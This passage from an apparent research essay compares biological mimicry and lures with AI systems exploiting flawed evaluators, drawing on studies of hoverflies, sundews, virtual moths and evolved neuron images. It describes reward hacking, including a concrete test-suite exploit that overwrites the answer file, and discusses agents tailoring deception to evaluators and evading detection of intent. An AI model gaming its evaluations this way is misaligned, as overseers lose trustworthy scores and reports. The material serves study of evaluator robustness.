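How good a mimic must be also depends on the predator. Mantises and crab spiders treated a blend that was half wasp much as they treated a wasp, while jumping spiders did so only when the blend was 75 per cent wasp. Baker, Taylor and colleagues (2024) point out in *How does viewing angle affect the perceived accuracy of Batesian mimicry* that people usually see hoverflies from above, whereas predators may approach from the side or below. People may therefore underestimate some mimics.

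The experiment with printed insects shows that well-trained great tits would avoid a better mimic more often than they avoid any living hoverfly, so something has kept hoverflies from improving. This could be the fly's body, although the experiment did not test bodily limits directly. Most predators in nature may also be less experienced or less observant than these great tits.

McLean and Herberstein (2021), in *Mimicry in motion and morphology*, tested for one possible bodily limit in Australian spiders and insects that mimic ants. If walking like an ant made it harder to be shaped like one, species that walked more like ants should be shaped less like them. They found no such pattern, but they had both measurements for only 15 species, and the comparison could not detect a limit that makes both kinds of mimicry worse.

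McLean and Herberstein found more support for the idea that predators lack information about mimics. A predator that avoids anything resembling an ant seldom learns what the mimics look like. They modelled this with a statistical classifier. When its training data included mimics, it mistook 26 per cent of the mimics for ants by their walk and 1 per cent by their outline from above. When the training data left mimics out, the errors rose to 44 and 15 per cent. Part of the increase came from a general shift towards labelling things as ants, since the classifier also missed far fewer real ants by their walk. The result still matters for artificial evaluators, because a reward model whose training data contain few exploits similarly lacks information about what it needs to detect.

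### Lures that need no model

Tagawa, Watanabe and colleagues (2026), in *Do carnivorous plants exploit prey perceptual bias?*, distinguish mimicry from the exploitation of a *perceptual bias*, a disproportionate response to some class of stimulus. Following earlier work, they consider such exploitation less constrained than mimicry and easier to evolve, because the deceiver doesn't need a specific model to copy.

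The sundew *Drosera finlaysonii* catches insects on sticky yellow-green leaves. Aphids, whiteflies and their relatives find plants partly by comparing the signals from green-sensitive and blue-sensitive cells in their eyes. Yellow produces a high green-to-blue ratio, and many of these insects prefer it to the green of an ordinary leaf. On an island off the coast of China, Tagawa and colleagues photographed sundews and the surrounding grasses and sedges, then calculated the ratio each would produce in an aphid's eyes. It averaged 2.90 for the sundews and 2.49 for their neighbours.

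The researchers next put sticky cards of four colours on plastic plants and left them out for eight hours on each of two days. Yellow cards, which had a ratio of 3.24, caught the most sap-sucking insects, followed by yellow-green cards. Green and white cards caught the fewest. White cards were the brightest, so brightness alone does not explain the result. Flies showed no preference among the colours.

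The yellow cards are good evidence that yellow attracts sap-suckers, but the sundews' catch that year did not match the cards' catch. Flies made up 65 per cent of the plants' prey and sap-suckers only 31 per cent, down from 68 per cent the year before. Tagawa and colleagues suggest that the plants may attract flies in some other way, that small insects may decay before anyone counts them, or that sap-suckers may have been scarce that year.

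Tagawa and colleagues also cannot exclude mimicry. Young and ageing leaves are often yellowish and rich in nutrients, so the insects may be mistaking the trap for a leaf of a particular food plant. The study also didn't compare how often deception evolves with and without a model, so we cannot conclude from it that one is less constrained. Deceiving without a model would remove one requirement, but the bodily ones would remain. A leaf with less chlorophyll photosynthesises less, and yellow may attract hoverflies that the sundew needs as pollinators. Tagawa and colleagues discuss these effects but did not measure them.

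A lure that works without a close match nearby may still benefit from one. Females of the Australian jewelled spider have bright yellow or white bands that attract flying insects to their webs. White (2024), in *Deceptive pollinator lures benefit from physical and perceptual proximity to flowers*, placed yellow flowers either 60 or 430 centimetres from the webs of 96 spiders. By fly vision, the flowers almost exactly matched the yellow spiders and differed clearly from the white ones. His fitted model gives these average numbers of insects hitting the web each hour:

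| | Flowers near | Flowers far |
|---|---|---|
| Colours match | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| Colours differ | 2.5 | 1.8 |

Matching the colour of flowers made no difference when the flowers were far away. When they were close, a spider of the wrong colour intercepted about 27 per cent less prey than a matching one, which is a measured disadvantage of having the same colour wherever she builds her web. Much of the benefit of nearby flowers probably comes from the insects that the flowers attract. White's experiment included no webs without spiders, so it cannot show how many insects would have hit the web anyway, although earlier experiments suggest that the spiders do attract prey.

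### Bodies compared with text, code and images

An AI agent whose output is text, code or images avoids most of these costs. Its advantage is larger over organisms that deceive with stripes than over those that use calls or scents, which are much more flexible.

| | Organism | Agent producing text, code or images |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per trial | A lifetime for a grown trait; energy and danger for a call | Computation and the evaluator's time |
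| Range of forms | Whatever its development can build | Whatever it can generate in the accepted format |
| Tailoring to one receiver | Little for a grown trait, more for behaviour | A separate output for each evaluator it can identify |
| Withdrawal | Rarely possible for a grown trait, easy for a call | Easy to stop, but copies may remain |

How long a trial takes an agent depends largely on the evaluator. A reward model can score an answer almost immediately, a test suite may take seconds or hours, and a human rater has to read the answer. Even if an agent can write a thousand versions of a misleading essay, it cannot find out which works best on a particular person unless that person reads many of them or the agent has a good substitute for the person's judgement.

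A wider range of forms gives an agent more possible exploits but also more good solutions, so it does not by itself favour exploits. For example, a program that can be written to recognise the test cases and print the expected answers can also be written to do the task properly.

The larger difference may be that an agent can tailor its deception to each target. A hoverfly has to show the same stripes to great tits and mantises, even though the two predators judge its appearance differently. Bolas spiders can tailor their signals to some extent. They attract male moths by imitating the female's scent, and Rubin and Kawahara report that they change the blend during the night to catch different species. But the spider's repertoire is small and inherited, whereas an agent can write a new message for each reader. To benefit from this, the agent needs some information about the reader, just as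 the spider relies on the time of night to match its blend to the moths.

Cuttlefish can change their colour and texture within moments, and frogs can stop calling. An agent can stop producing an exploit just as easily, but may find it harder to remove the evidence. A frog's call is gone once the sound and ripples die away, while developers can save every answer an agent gives and examine it months later with a better test. These records protect developers only if they are kept and the agent cannot alter them.

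### When an agent has to act in the physical world

An agent that controls a robot or a laboratory faces some of the difficulties that an organism does. Taylor and colleagues could design their artificial insects freely on a computer, but their printer could not make transparent wings, and antennae as thin as a real insect's broke. Birds could tell at least some of the printed insects from dead real ones. Each attempt also took time, and the great tits needed three weeks of training before the main test could start.

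Noise makes physical trials less informative. In White's experiment, the standard errors imply that spiders in the same treatment typically differed from their group's average by about 1.1 insects an hour. Near flowers, matching the colour added 0.94. If those variations follow a normal distribution, someone who watched one matching and one mismatched spider would pick the worse lure about 28 per cent of the time. More trials help, but slowly. The standard error of the difference between two lures is

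σ · √(2/n)

where σ is the variation between spiders and n the number tested with each lure. Detecting a difference half as large with the same confidence takes four times as many spiders. A test suite that returns the same score for the same program every time avoids this problem, though human raters do not.

Failed attempts in the physical world can also change the evaluator. The great tits became better at telling the blends from wasps as they met more blends. A failed attempt to deceive people may use up materials, damage equipment or leave evidence for a supervisor to find. An agent can practise in a simulation to save money and time, but an exploit that depends on an error in the simulation will not work outside it. An agent can avoid some of these limits by using text to persuade a person to act for it, but it then has to wait for the person and may arouse suspicion.

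### What no body could make

The best evidence that animals can be deceived by signals that no body could produce comes from artificial objects, such as the fast-flashing wing pattern that attracted male fritillaries, the beer bottles that attracted beetles and the asphalt that attracted mayflies. No fritillary can beat her wings that fast, and it is hard to imagine an animal growing glass or asphalt. Gulls, however, could probably evolve the white rings that excited their chicks. Many of the other dummies that animals prefer may also have forms that a body could produce, but that would harm the animal.

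An exploit's absence from nature is poor evidence that it was impossible. It may have been too costly, attracted too many enemies, or required useless intermediate forms, or evolution may not have had time to find it. Even a complete list of biologically impossible forms would not show how many of them would work as exploits. The known successes are a biased sample, and nobody has tested a random sample.

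In another experiment with wild birds, Taylor and colleagues printed four forms that exaggerated the differences between two wasp species, going beyond either one. These forms gave less protection the further they were from a real wasp, so unfamiliar and exaggerated shapes do not automatically fool birds. But four shapes that vary only along the differences between two wasps are far too few to estimate what share of all other shapes would do so.

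## Theory of search: selection and planning

Some exploits that a plant or animal could have grown may be absent from nature because natural selection had no way of reaching them. A different kind of searcher might have reached them easily. Biologists and computer scientists have worked out some of what different searchers can reach and how long they take. These results bear on the premise that a stronger searcher finds whatever a weaker one finds, only sooner.

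### Two ways of classifying optimizers

Abram Demski's *Selection vs Control*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, sorts optimizers by whether they can try an option and then take it back. A selection process can produce any candidate, get its score and move on to the next, and only its final choice counts. A control process, such as Demski's example of a heat-seeking missile, gets only one path through the world, and every step on it counts. A post that builds on his, *Control vs Selection*, contrasts the missile with a device that could teleport you to any point in space and back, letting you check one place at a time for the target.

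Which of these is possible depends largely on the resources and risk each evaluation involves. If evaluations involve neither, a searcher can check every candidate and keep the best. As either increases, it has to choose its trials more carefully, and a searcher that can't run any trials has to commit to one candidate without testing it. An AI system in training may receive millions of scores from a reward model, which puts it near the selection end. An agent that tries to mislead its supervisor on a single occasion is near the control end, because a failed attempt has consequences.

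Demski uses "selection" more broadly than biologists do. A chess program tries many moves in its own model of the game before making one on the board, and he calls this selection inside a controller. It is planning in the sense used so far, since the program predicts which move will work before the opponent sees it. The main weakness of such a search, as Demski points out, is that it can only be as good as the model it runs in.

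*Optimisation*, another online post, draws a distinction closer to the one between selection and planning. It separates behaviour guided by predictions, such as a hacker's search for a way into a secure system, from behaviour shaped by selection, such as bacteria's resistance to antibiotics. A predictive optimizer can usually adapt to new circumstances as long as its model still holds, while the products of selection often fail in unfamiliar conditions. For example, an orchid whose only pollinator dies out cannot work out what would attract another insect.

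Many real searchers combine selection and planning. Dog breeders choose parents they predict will have good puppies, then keep the puppies that turn out well. Some search programs build a statistical model of which candidates score highly and use it to decide what to test next.

### How much selection can learn in a generation

We can compare searchers by how much information they gain from each round of trials. A trait that needs n particular letters of DNA takes 2n bits to specify, because each letter is one of four. *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* repeats an old argument about how quickly selection can supply those bits. If two parents have 16 children and two survive, selection has kept one child in eight, which supplies at most log₂ 8 = 3 bits per generation.

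Later estimates differ enormously. Worden argued in 1995 that selection typically adds only a small fraction of a bit per generation to the part of the phenotype it acts on. MacKay calculated in 1999 that a population gains up to about 1 bit per generation if mutation is the only source of variation, but roughly √G bits if parents' genes recombine, where G is the size of the genome in bits. For a genome of a million bits, that is about 1,000 bits per generation. Recombination helps because one descendant can inherit good variants that arose in different ancestors, whereas without it those variants compete. But MacKay's model assumes that each gene adds a fixed amount to fitness regardless of the other genes, and real genes often interact.

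Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, explain why some of the early limits were so strict. They measure information by how far selection shifts the likely state of a population from where chance alone would have taken it. They prove that the gain in one generation, ΔD, obeys

ΔD ≤ k · N · C

where N is the size of the population and C measures how much fitness varies within it. The factor k is 1 for asexual reproduction and 2 when selection acts on both parents.

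Selection is most efficient when it is weak, and can then gain up to N bits per unit of C. At the other extreme, suppose one individual in a population of 100 carries a new gene and only its offspring survive. The gene takes over in a single generation, which yields log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits. C is also 6.6, so the bound would allow about 660 bits. Most of the selection makes the takeover fast rather than likely. Hledík and colleagues attribute the stricter early limits, including Worden's, to models that left out chance and so described only this inefficient case.

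These limits may hinder deception less than they appear to. Suppose an exploit needs 50 exact letters of DNA, or 100 bits. A population that gains a hundredth of a bit per generation could in principle gain that much in 10,000 generations, and *Ophrys* orchids have had about 200,000 generations in their recent bursts of speciation alone. A shortage of information is therefore a poor explanation for why any single exploit is missing.

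The same calculation applies to an AI system's trials. A test that only passes or fails a program supplies at most 1 bit per run, and a score with 100 levels supplies at most about 6.6 bits. An error message that identifies the faulty line can supply considerably more, but only to a searcher that can interpret it.

Leslie Valiant, a computer scientist, made the value of such detail precise in a 2009 paper that treats evolution as a restricted form of learning. An ordinary learner sees individual cases with the right answer to each. In Valiant's model, an organism's genes encode a rule for responding to its surroundings, and selection depends only on how well each variant of the rule performs on average. A class of rules is *evolvable* if small changes can bring a population close to the best rule without the number of organisms or generations needed growing unmanageably as the problem gets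 larger.

Some rules that are easy to learn are not evolvable. For example, the correct response to 100 randomly set switches might depend on whether an odd number of switches in a hidden group are on. A rule that uses the wrong group will be right exactly half the time, even if its group differs from the hidden one by a single switch. Selection therefore can't favor wrong rules that are closer to the correct one, and there are more than 10³⁰ groups to try. A learner that sees the individual cases can treat each one as an equation and solve for the group after a little over 100 cases, provided they contain no errors.

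Natural selection would almost never find an exploit with this structure, but an agent that can study the evaluator's individual decisions could find it easily. Valiant's result does not establish how many exploits are like this. The switches are also an extreme case, because most animals still respond to a poor imitation, only more weakly.

### Crossing a fitness valley

Natural selection also has trouble with *fitness valleys*, in which every intermediate form does worse than both the starting point and the destination. Take a haploid population (one copy of each gene per individual) of 1,000,000, in which each site in the DNA mutates in a specified way once in 100,000,000 copies. This is close to the overall rate of copying errors in mammals. The number of individuals born each generation with one specified mutation is on average

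1,000,000 × 10⁻⁸ = 0.01

so the mutation arises about once every 100 generations. If an exploit needs two specified mutations and either alone is lethal, both have to arise in the same individual at once. The average number per generation is then

1,000,000 × 10⁻⁸ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁻¹⁰

and the wait is about 10 billion generations. At one generation a year, that is more than twice the age of the Earth. Recombination does not help, because no carrier of a single mutation lives long enough to mate.

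The wait is so long mainly because either mutation alone is lethal. If each alone reduced survival by only 1 per cent, selection would remove carriers slowly, and the population would contain about one carrier of each kind at any time. Each carrier would have a 1 in 100 million chance per generation of acquiring the second mutation, so the pair would arise roughly every 50 million generations. That is still very slow, but 200 times faster than in the lethal case. Both figures are waits for the pair to appear, and it may have to appear many times before it spreads, because most new mutations disappear by chance even when they are useful.

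An evaluator of computer code can have a valley of the same shape. Suppose a test suite compares a program's output with a file of correct answers that the program can overwrite. A program that replaces every answer in the file with zero but still prints the real answers will fail, and so will one that prints only zeros but leaves the file alone. A program that overwrites the file and prints zeros gets full marks. A searcher that changes one thing at a time and keeps only improvements will discard either half of this exploit. A planner that understands how the comparison works can write both halves at once and succeed on its first trial.

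The planner's model doesn't have to be perfect to be useful. Suppose an exploit needs particular changes to two lines of a 1,000-line program, and each line has 50 possible changes, which makes about 1.25 billion combinations. A planner that narrows the search to ten suspicious lines has only 112,500 left to try. But if either of the two necessary lines is not among the ten, it won't find the exploit until it revises its model.

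A searcher can also cross a fitness valley without foresight if it can keep candidates that fail. An animal with a lethal mutation leaves no descendants to acquire the second mutation needed to cross, whereas a search program can save a candidate that scored zero and keep modifying it. Part of an AI system's advantage over evolution would therefore come from its ability to store failed candidates rather than from intelligence.

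Fitness valleys also bias the natural record. Evolution has mostly found exploits that it could reach gradually, as it probably did with *Ophrys*. A planner might find kinds of exploits that evolution rarely reaches, and even a long list of mimics would be little help in predicting what those would look like.

### When the stronger searcher finds the same exploit sooner

The premise "whatever a weak searcher finds, a stronger one finds sooner" needs two conditions. Let R₁ be the reachable set of the weaker searcher and R₂ that of the stronger. Let T₁(x) and T₂(x) be the average number of trials each makes before it tries candidate x. The premise holds if R₂ contains all of R₁, and if

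T₂(x) ≤ T₁(x)

for every exploit x in R₁. Put like this, the premise is true by definition, so what matters is whether real searchers meet the conditions.

A stronger optimizer does not necessarily meet either condition, because strength refers only to the scores a searcher reaches. A weak searcher may get stuck on an exploit that scores 0.8, while a stronger one may go straight to good work that scores 0.95 and never try the exploit. A larger reachable set can also slow a search. Without guidance, a searcher that tries candidates in random order needs about 500 trials on average to find a particular one among 1,000, and about 500,000 to find it among 1,000,000.

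Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, makes a similar distinction for language models. He compares three ways of raising a model's score: retraining it, generating several outputs and keeping the best, and rewriting its standing instructions. Each method can produce a certain class of *policies*, where a policy is how likely the model is to give each possible output. For each policy, Wahi measures the gap between its average score and its average true quality. If method B can produce every policy that method A can, B's largest possible gap is at least as large as A's, because B can also produce A's worst policy. Wahi stresses that this does not show which method will find the larger gap with the same computing power, since a structured search of a small class may reach an exploit that a search of a larger class misses.

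The simplest of these methods to analyse is *best-of-n*, in which the model generates n outputs and the evaluator picks the one with the highest score. Wahi credits Beirami and colleagues with a limit on how far this can shift the model's behaviour. The *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, is at most

log n − (n − 1)/n

between the selected outputs and the model's ordinary ones. With natural logarithms, this is about 1.2 for n = 8 and 5.9 for n = 1,000. So 125 times as many trials raise the limit only fivefold. Best-of-n also cannot return anything that the model would never have produced by itself.

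A small shift can do a lot of damage. Wahi shows this with a hypothetical example in which two evaluators score a model that has five possible outputs. One evaluator overrates outputs the model rarely gives, and the other overrates its most common output.

| Output | Share of ordinary outputs | True quality | Score if the defect is rare | Score if the defect is common |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
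| b | 30% | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 16% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d | 3.5% | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Wahi's formula for the selected outputs then gives their average true quality for any n:

| Outputs generated (n) | True quality, rare defect | True quality, common defect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.48 | 0.18 |
| 8 | 0.68 | 0.00 |
| 100 | 0.29 | 0.00 |
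| 1,000 | 0.10 | 0.00 |

When the defect is rare, moderate selection helps. The best of eight outputs is usually the good output c, because the overrated output e seldom turns up. With 1,000 outputs, e almost always turns up and wins. When the defect is common, even the weakest search finds it immediately, so a stronger search changes little. The limit on divergence is the same for both evaluators, so a developer can't use it to determine which case applies.

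Wahi also tries a more restricted method, a stand-in for rewriting the instructions, which can only make the outputs at one end of a fixed scale more likely. With the rare defect, the restriction keeps the method from concentrating on e, so true quality ends at 0.60, whereas with best-of-n it tends toward 0.10. With the common defect, the restricted method's true quality drops to 0.04. Limiting the searcher therefore protects well against some defects but hardly at all against others.

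The numbers are invented, and Wahi reports no new experiments on language models, so the example cannot show which type of defect is more common. It does give the premise some support for exploits that are rare in ordinary behaviour and score higher than good work, because more search matters most for these. However, best-of-1,000 is stronger than best-of-8 only because it makes more trials, so the example does not cover a searcher that makes better use of the same number of trials.

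### What blind search can find and planning can miss

Selection does not need any belief about where an evaluator's flaw lies. If each random trial has a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of hitting the flaw, the chance of at least one hit in 1,000,000 trials is

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.63

and three million trials raise it to 95 per cent. A planner whose model of the evaluator leaves the flaw out never aims for it, no matter how well it reasons about everything else. The evolved program that relied on the order in which a logic engine evaluated its rules was a genuine solution, but it shows the same advantage, because the experimenters hadn't thought of that route.

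Selection can also correct planners. *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* describes many systems as a fast inner search nested in a slow outer one, such as bankruptcy or natural selection. The inner search learns efficiently but may pursue the wrong thing, which the outer search can correct because it responds to actual outcomes, though wastefully. For example, a company can plan in detail from a false picture of its customers, but bankruptcy will eventually remove it. This arrangement can also spread exploits if the outer search uses a flawed evaluator. If a developer copies the agents whose work scores best, an agent that scores well by accidentally exploiting the scoring will be copied too, and the exploit will spread without any agent planning it.

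In 2026, online discussion of ideas that spread between AI systems included the argument that selection may search more widely than planning. Any one system can reason through only a small part of what might make an idea spread. Many systems that repeat, alter and drop ideas may together explore more possibilities and get better feedback, because they test the ideas on real recipients. Human culture seems to have worked this way. For example, people developed elaborate ways of preparing food that removed poisons, often without knowing why the steps mattered. The argument is tentative and includes no measurement of how many possibilities selection or planning covers.

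If developers learned to detect when an AI system intends to deceive them, they would catch planners, which have to represent a deception in order to plan it, but they would miss a false idea that spread because it was persuasive and that every system repeating it sincerely believes. Those systems have no intent to detect, just as an orchid that deceives its pollinators has none.

A planner can also run a blind search. An AI agent could write a genetic algorithm, which breeds and tests candidate solutions, as a programmer can when they don't see how to solve a problem. If the agent spends a tenth of its trials on random candidates, it needs ten times as many trials in total as a purely blind search to have the same chance of finding an unsuspected flaw, but it keeps nearly all the benefit of planning on the rest. The planner can then find every exploit that the blind search can, although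 it takes longer to find the ones it did not foresee.

The strength of this reply depends on how many trials the agent can run. An agent with unlimited use of a copy of the reward model can easily make a million random attempts, but one that has to convince a human reviewer cannot. The agent also has to test its random candidates on the real evaluator or an exact copy, because a simulation built from its own model would leave out the same flaw the model leaves out.

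### Ability and motive

A planner that could find an exploit does not necessarily look for one. Some researchers in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue what people intend, distinguish an agent that aims for a high evaluation from one that aims for whatever the evaluation was meant to track. Suppose two AI systems write code for the test suite with the unprotected answer file. The first chooses the plan that will pass the most tests, while the second chooses the plan that will make the program work and uses the tests as evidence of whether it does. On most tasks they would write much the same code. If both notice that they can overwrite the answers, the first will consider this an excellent plan, and the second will treat it as a fault to report.

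The difference becomes more important as the agents consider more options. Suppose all the available plans are equally good and the evaluator's errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of one point. The highest-rated of 10 plans will be overrated by about 1.5 points on average, the highest of 1,000 by 3.2 and the highest of 1,000,000 by 4.9. This effect is called the *optimizer's curse*, and it occurs even if nobody is trying to mislead the evaluator. An agent that aims for a high evaluation also has a reason to design plans that the evaluator will greatly overrate. An agent that wants the program to work can overrate its own plans too, but it benefits from correcting those errors.

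Some people who make this distinction argue that no evaluator will withstand a sufficiently capable agent of the first sort, even for a goal as simple as planting flowers. They reject the common hope that checking a plan is easier than making one, because the agent can design the plan to defeat the check. This argument is persuasive for evaluators that judge complicated plans by their likely effects, but less so for narrow tasks. For example, a program that checks whether two whole numbers multiply to give a third has no errors for the agent to exploit, as long as the agent can't alter the program or the computer it runs on.

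A good motive also gives less protection against exploits during training than afterwards. If an agent that wants its code to work happens to produce an exploit, a training process that rewards high scores will strengthen whatever behaviour led to it. Enough of this could turn the agent into one that aims for high scores. Evidence of ability alone therefore does not show that capable AI agents *will* exploit their evaluators. That claim also requires either that the agents aim for the evaluation or that something else keeps selecting the ones that exploit it.

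### Is evolution any guide to AI training?

Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, rejects a family of arguments that use evolution to draw conclusions about AI. The "sharp left turn" is a predicted moment when AI capabilities jump suddenly and the methods for keeping AI aligned stop working. People who expect it often point out that human abilities grew very rapidly within a few thousand generations, while human genes barely changed.

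Pope thinks the leap in human abilities came when culture began to preserve some of what individuals learned. Most animals lose nearly all their learning at death. If a brain updates itself twice a second, it makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation, whereas natural selection makes one. Pope calculates that even if only one part in 10,000 of that learning survives, culture advances about 100,000 times faster than genetic evolution. AI developers do not waste learning on anything like the scale of what is lost between animal generations. To reproduce the conditions behind the human leap, they would have to build a learner inside their training process, give it roughly a billion times more optimization than the process itself, and leave it unsupervised.

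Pope raises a related objection to using contraception as evidence that trained AI systems will pursue the wrong goals. The usual argument is that evolution trained humans in one environment and they now misbehave in another. Pope replies that each person's brain learns afresh from the world around it, so ancient and modern people are more like two separate training runs than one trained system moved to a new environment. His general rule is that once we understand why something happened in evolution, and know that the cause is absent from AI development, we should stop citing evolution as evidence about AI at all.

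The argument from mimics and lures passes this test better than the arguments Pope had in mind, because it depends only on selection by a flawed evaluator, not on a sudden leap or on what humans came to want. Best-of-n selects a language model's outputs in almost exactly this way, so Pope's objection has little force against the claim that selection on a flawed score can favour exploits.

It has more force when the searcher is *gradient descent*, the usual method of training neural networks, which calculates how to adjust every connection slightly to reduce the error. Readers of *Optimisation* disagree about whether this resembles natural selection. One objects that gradient descent has no population, so nothing competes or gets rejected. Another replies that both processes take small local steps with little or no foresight, and that gradient descent in effect selects the best of all the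 small steps available. The similarity that matters here is that both make high-scoring behaviour more common, whether or not the score is deserved. They may reach different exploits, and comparing them requires experiments that train the same model both ways.

The target of natural selection often moves, whereas a reward model can stay fixed throughout a training run, and this difference makes exploits more likely in AI. Pale peppered moths did better on clean English trees, dark ones did better once soot had blackened the bark, and pale ones did better again when the air cleared. When the reward model is fixed, the search's progress towards an error in it can accumulate.

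Pope's figures also lend some support to the claim about speed. If learning within a lifetime, preserved by culture, moves 100,000 times faster than genetic evolution, then one kind of search has already far outpaced another. But Pope attributes the speed to the number of updates and how much people retain, and only partly to better learning at each step. His figures therefore do not show how much faster foresight makes a search when the number of trials is the same.

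Pope is most clearly right that evidence from AI training should be consulted before evidence from evolution. Developers can observe an AI system's training directly and repeat it with one thing changed, which no one can do with the evolution of an orchid species. If such tests showed that stronger AI systems exploit their evaluators less often, that result should outweigh any number of examples of orchids deceiving wasps.

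## Laboratory comparisons of search methods

Few experiments have tested search methods of different strengths against the same evaluator, but several come close. Some record the responses of a living evaluator, and others run two or more search methods against the same program.

### Moths bred by blue jays

Blue jays eat moths that rest on tree trunks, and they can learn to find pictures of moths on a screen. *Visual Predators Select for Crypticity and Polymorphism in Virtual Prey* (Bond and Kamil, 2002) describes how this skill was used to breed camouflaged virtual moths. The moths were grey triangles about 6 millimetres high, with wing patterns set by a string of digital genes. Four captive jays searched for them on a speckled background, one picture at a time, and got a food pellet for pecking at a moth. Half the pictures contained no moth.

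At the end of each day a program bred a new generation of 200 moths. A moth that the jays had missed was 2.5 times as likely to become a parent as the average moth they had found. Bond and Kamil continued for 100 generations and repeated the process three times from the same ancestors, so each lineage included 20,000 moth presentations. A missed moth is an exploit in the sense used here, because the jay judges a picture containing food to be empty.

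Bond and Kamil measured camouflage with an index of how closely a moth's mix of grey levels matched the background. The index rose from 0.47 to 0.60, more than in simulated lineages whose parents were chosen at random. The jays were more likely to miss moths that scored higher on the index, overlooking 8 per cent of the least camouflaged and 24 per cent of the most camouflaged.

Yet the jays' average accuracy hardly changed within a lineage, and improved from one lineage to the next. The jays seem to have searched for the features of whichever moths were common at the time. Well-camouflaged moths that looked unlike the last one found were more likely to escape, and the variety of the moths nearly doubled.

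In the most useful comparison, Bond and Kamil replaced the live jays with a formula. They worked out how a moth's camouflage affected its average chance of escaping the jays, then used that fixed relationship to select parents in 200 more lineages. Camouflage improved faster and further than it had with live jays. This supports the earlier point that a search makes more progress against an evaluator that does not adapt. But the comparison was uneven, because the formula selected moths directly on the index that Bond and Kamil used to measure progress, while the jays could respond to anything they noticed.

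A flexible evaluator can still fail. In an earlier experiment that gave jays the same task, Bond and Kamil introduced a new type of moth that the birds rarely found, and it drove every other type to extinction.

### Images evolved for neurons

Unlike the moth experiment, which changed only the evaluator, experiments on the visual system have kept the evaluator the same and changed the search method. The evaluator is a neuron, and the score is its firing rate. In *Evolving Images for Visual Neurons Using a Deep Generative Network*, Ponce, Xiao and colleagues (2019) recorded from the visual cortex of awake macaques. A generative network turned lists of numbers into pictures, and a genetic algorithm kept and recombined the lists whose pictures made the neuron fire most. The evolved images activated neurons more than large numbers of natural images did, although the algorithm started with no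 information about what the neurons responded to.

It is hard to say how much such a search gains over natural images, because nobody can show a monkey every photograph. Xiao and Kreiman (2020), in *XDream*, got round this by running the same method on units in image-recognition networks. They allowed 10,000 images per search, which they consider practical with living neurons. For one unit trained to detect goldfish, the results were:

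| Search | Images tried | Highest activation |
|---|---|---|
| Random photographs | 10,000 | 30.67 |
| Every photograph in a large collection | about 1.4 million | 40.55 |
| Genetic algorithm with an image generator | 10,000 | 72.42 |

The genetic algorithm beat the whole collection by 79 per cent with less than 1 per cent of the trials. However, it could produce images that no photograph contains, so the two methods in the table differ in which images they could reach as well as in how they searched.

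Other groups used methods much closer to planning. Bashivan et al. (2019) used a neural network that predicts the responses of neurons in V4, a middle stage of the macaque visual system. They designed images by using the network's gradients to find which changes would raise the predicted response, and only then showed the images to the monkeys. The targeted neurons were about 40 per cent more active on average than with natural images. In a similar study of mice that year, Edgar Walker and colleagues designed images that activated neurons in the primary visual cortex more strongly than control images did.

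According to Xiao and Kreiman, a fitted model can be queried without limit, but testing images directly on the neuron avoids producing images that work only on the model. The published results do not show which approach needs fewer trials, because the groups recorded from different brain areas and compared their images with different natural ones. The groups that used a model also had to record many responses first to fit it.

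Binxu Wang and Carlos Ponce made a more direct comparison in 2022. They tested a range of search methods on artificial units, and CMA, an evolutionary method that adjusts the size and direction of its random changes as it goes, did best. Its activations were 66 per cent higher than the genetic algorithm's on those units and 44 per cent higher on neurons in monkeys. This is some of the best evidence that a stronger search method can push a living evaluator's response further. However, neither method predicts which image will succeed, so the experiment doesn't test the effect of foresight.

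Which method is stronger also depends on the evaluator. Xiao and Kreiman compared the genetic algorithm with two methods that estimate which direction of change would raise the score. Without noise, both methods beat the genetic algorithm on units near the output of a network but did worse on units in earlier layers. When they added noise like that of real neurons, the genetic algorithm matched or beat the other two methods in every layer tested.

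The noise most impaired the method that compares scores before and after small changes. As with the spiders' lures, chance variation can hide a small improvement. In Xiao and Kreiman's model, if a change to the image raises the number of times a neuron is expected to fire from 20 to 21, the random variation in the difference is about six times as large as the improvement. A method that works well with an exact evaluator may therefore work poorly with a noisy one.

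An image that makes a neuron fire very strongly is not necessarily an exploit. *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds* notes that most neurons in the visual cortex respond strongly to images with little in common, so that a single neuron might respond to a centipede, a truck and a bridge. Biologists know what a male wasp's response to scent is for, but they often do not know what a particular neuron is supposed to detect, so they cannot say that an evolved image lacks it. A neuron's firing also does not reveal what the monkey thinks the picture shows.

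### A fourfold response that no brain gave

Some parts of the brain respond fairly selectively, such as the fusiform face area, which responds more to faces than to other objects. In *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, Bladon and Bent (2026) designed images for this area using TRIBE v2, a model that predicts the brain activity an fMRI scanner would record while someone watches a video. They adjusted a still image in 3,000 small steps to raise the area's predicted activity relative to the rest of the cortex.

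For the image from the best of five attempts, a model predicted a response of 0.339, about four times the 0.080 it predicted for a portrait photograph. Bladon and Bent did not scan anyone, so nobody knows whether a real face area would respond this way.

The ratio is also less reliable than it appears, because the model's scale has an arbitrary zero. Images of random noise scored about −0.02, and measured from that score, the advantage is 3.6 times. A more serious problem is that the comparison used a single photograph. The number of photographs can matter considerably. In the goldfish experiment, the best of 1.4 million scored about a third higher than the best of 10,000.

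All five images contained features such as eyes and noses, so the search partly reproduced what the area is known to respond to. Bladon and Bent still describe the images as adversarial super-stimuli. In a colour version, the search added a fine texture that raised the predicted response further without making the face clearer. This is good evidence that gradient search can exploit a model of the brain, but weak evidence that it can do the same to the brain itself.

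### Fooling images and a bug in Q*bert

Researchers were comparing evolution with gradient search on artificial evaluators well before this. In 2015, Anh Nguyen, Jason Yosinski and Jeff Clune evolved pictures to maximize the confidence of image classifiers. In fewer than 50 generations, evolution produced patterns resembling television static that a classifier of handwritten digits labelled as digits with 99.99 per cent confidence.

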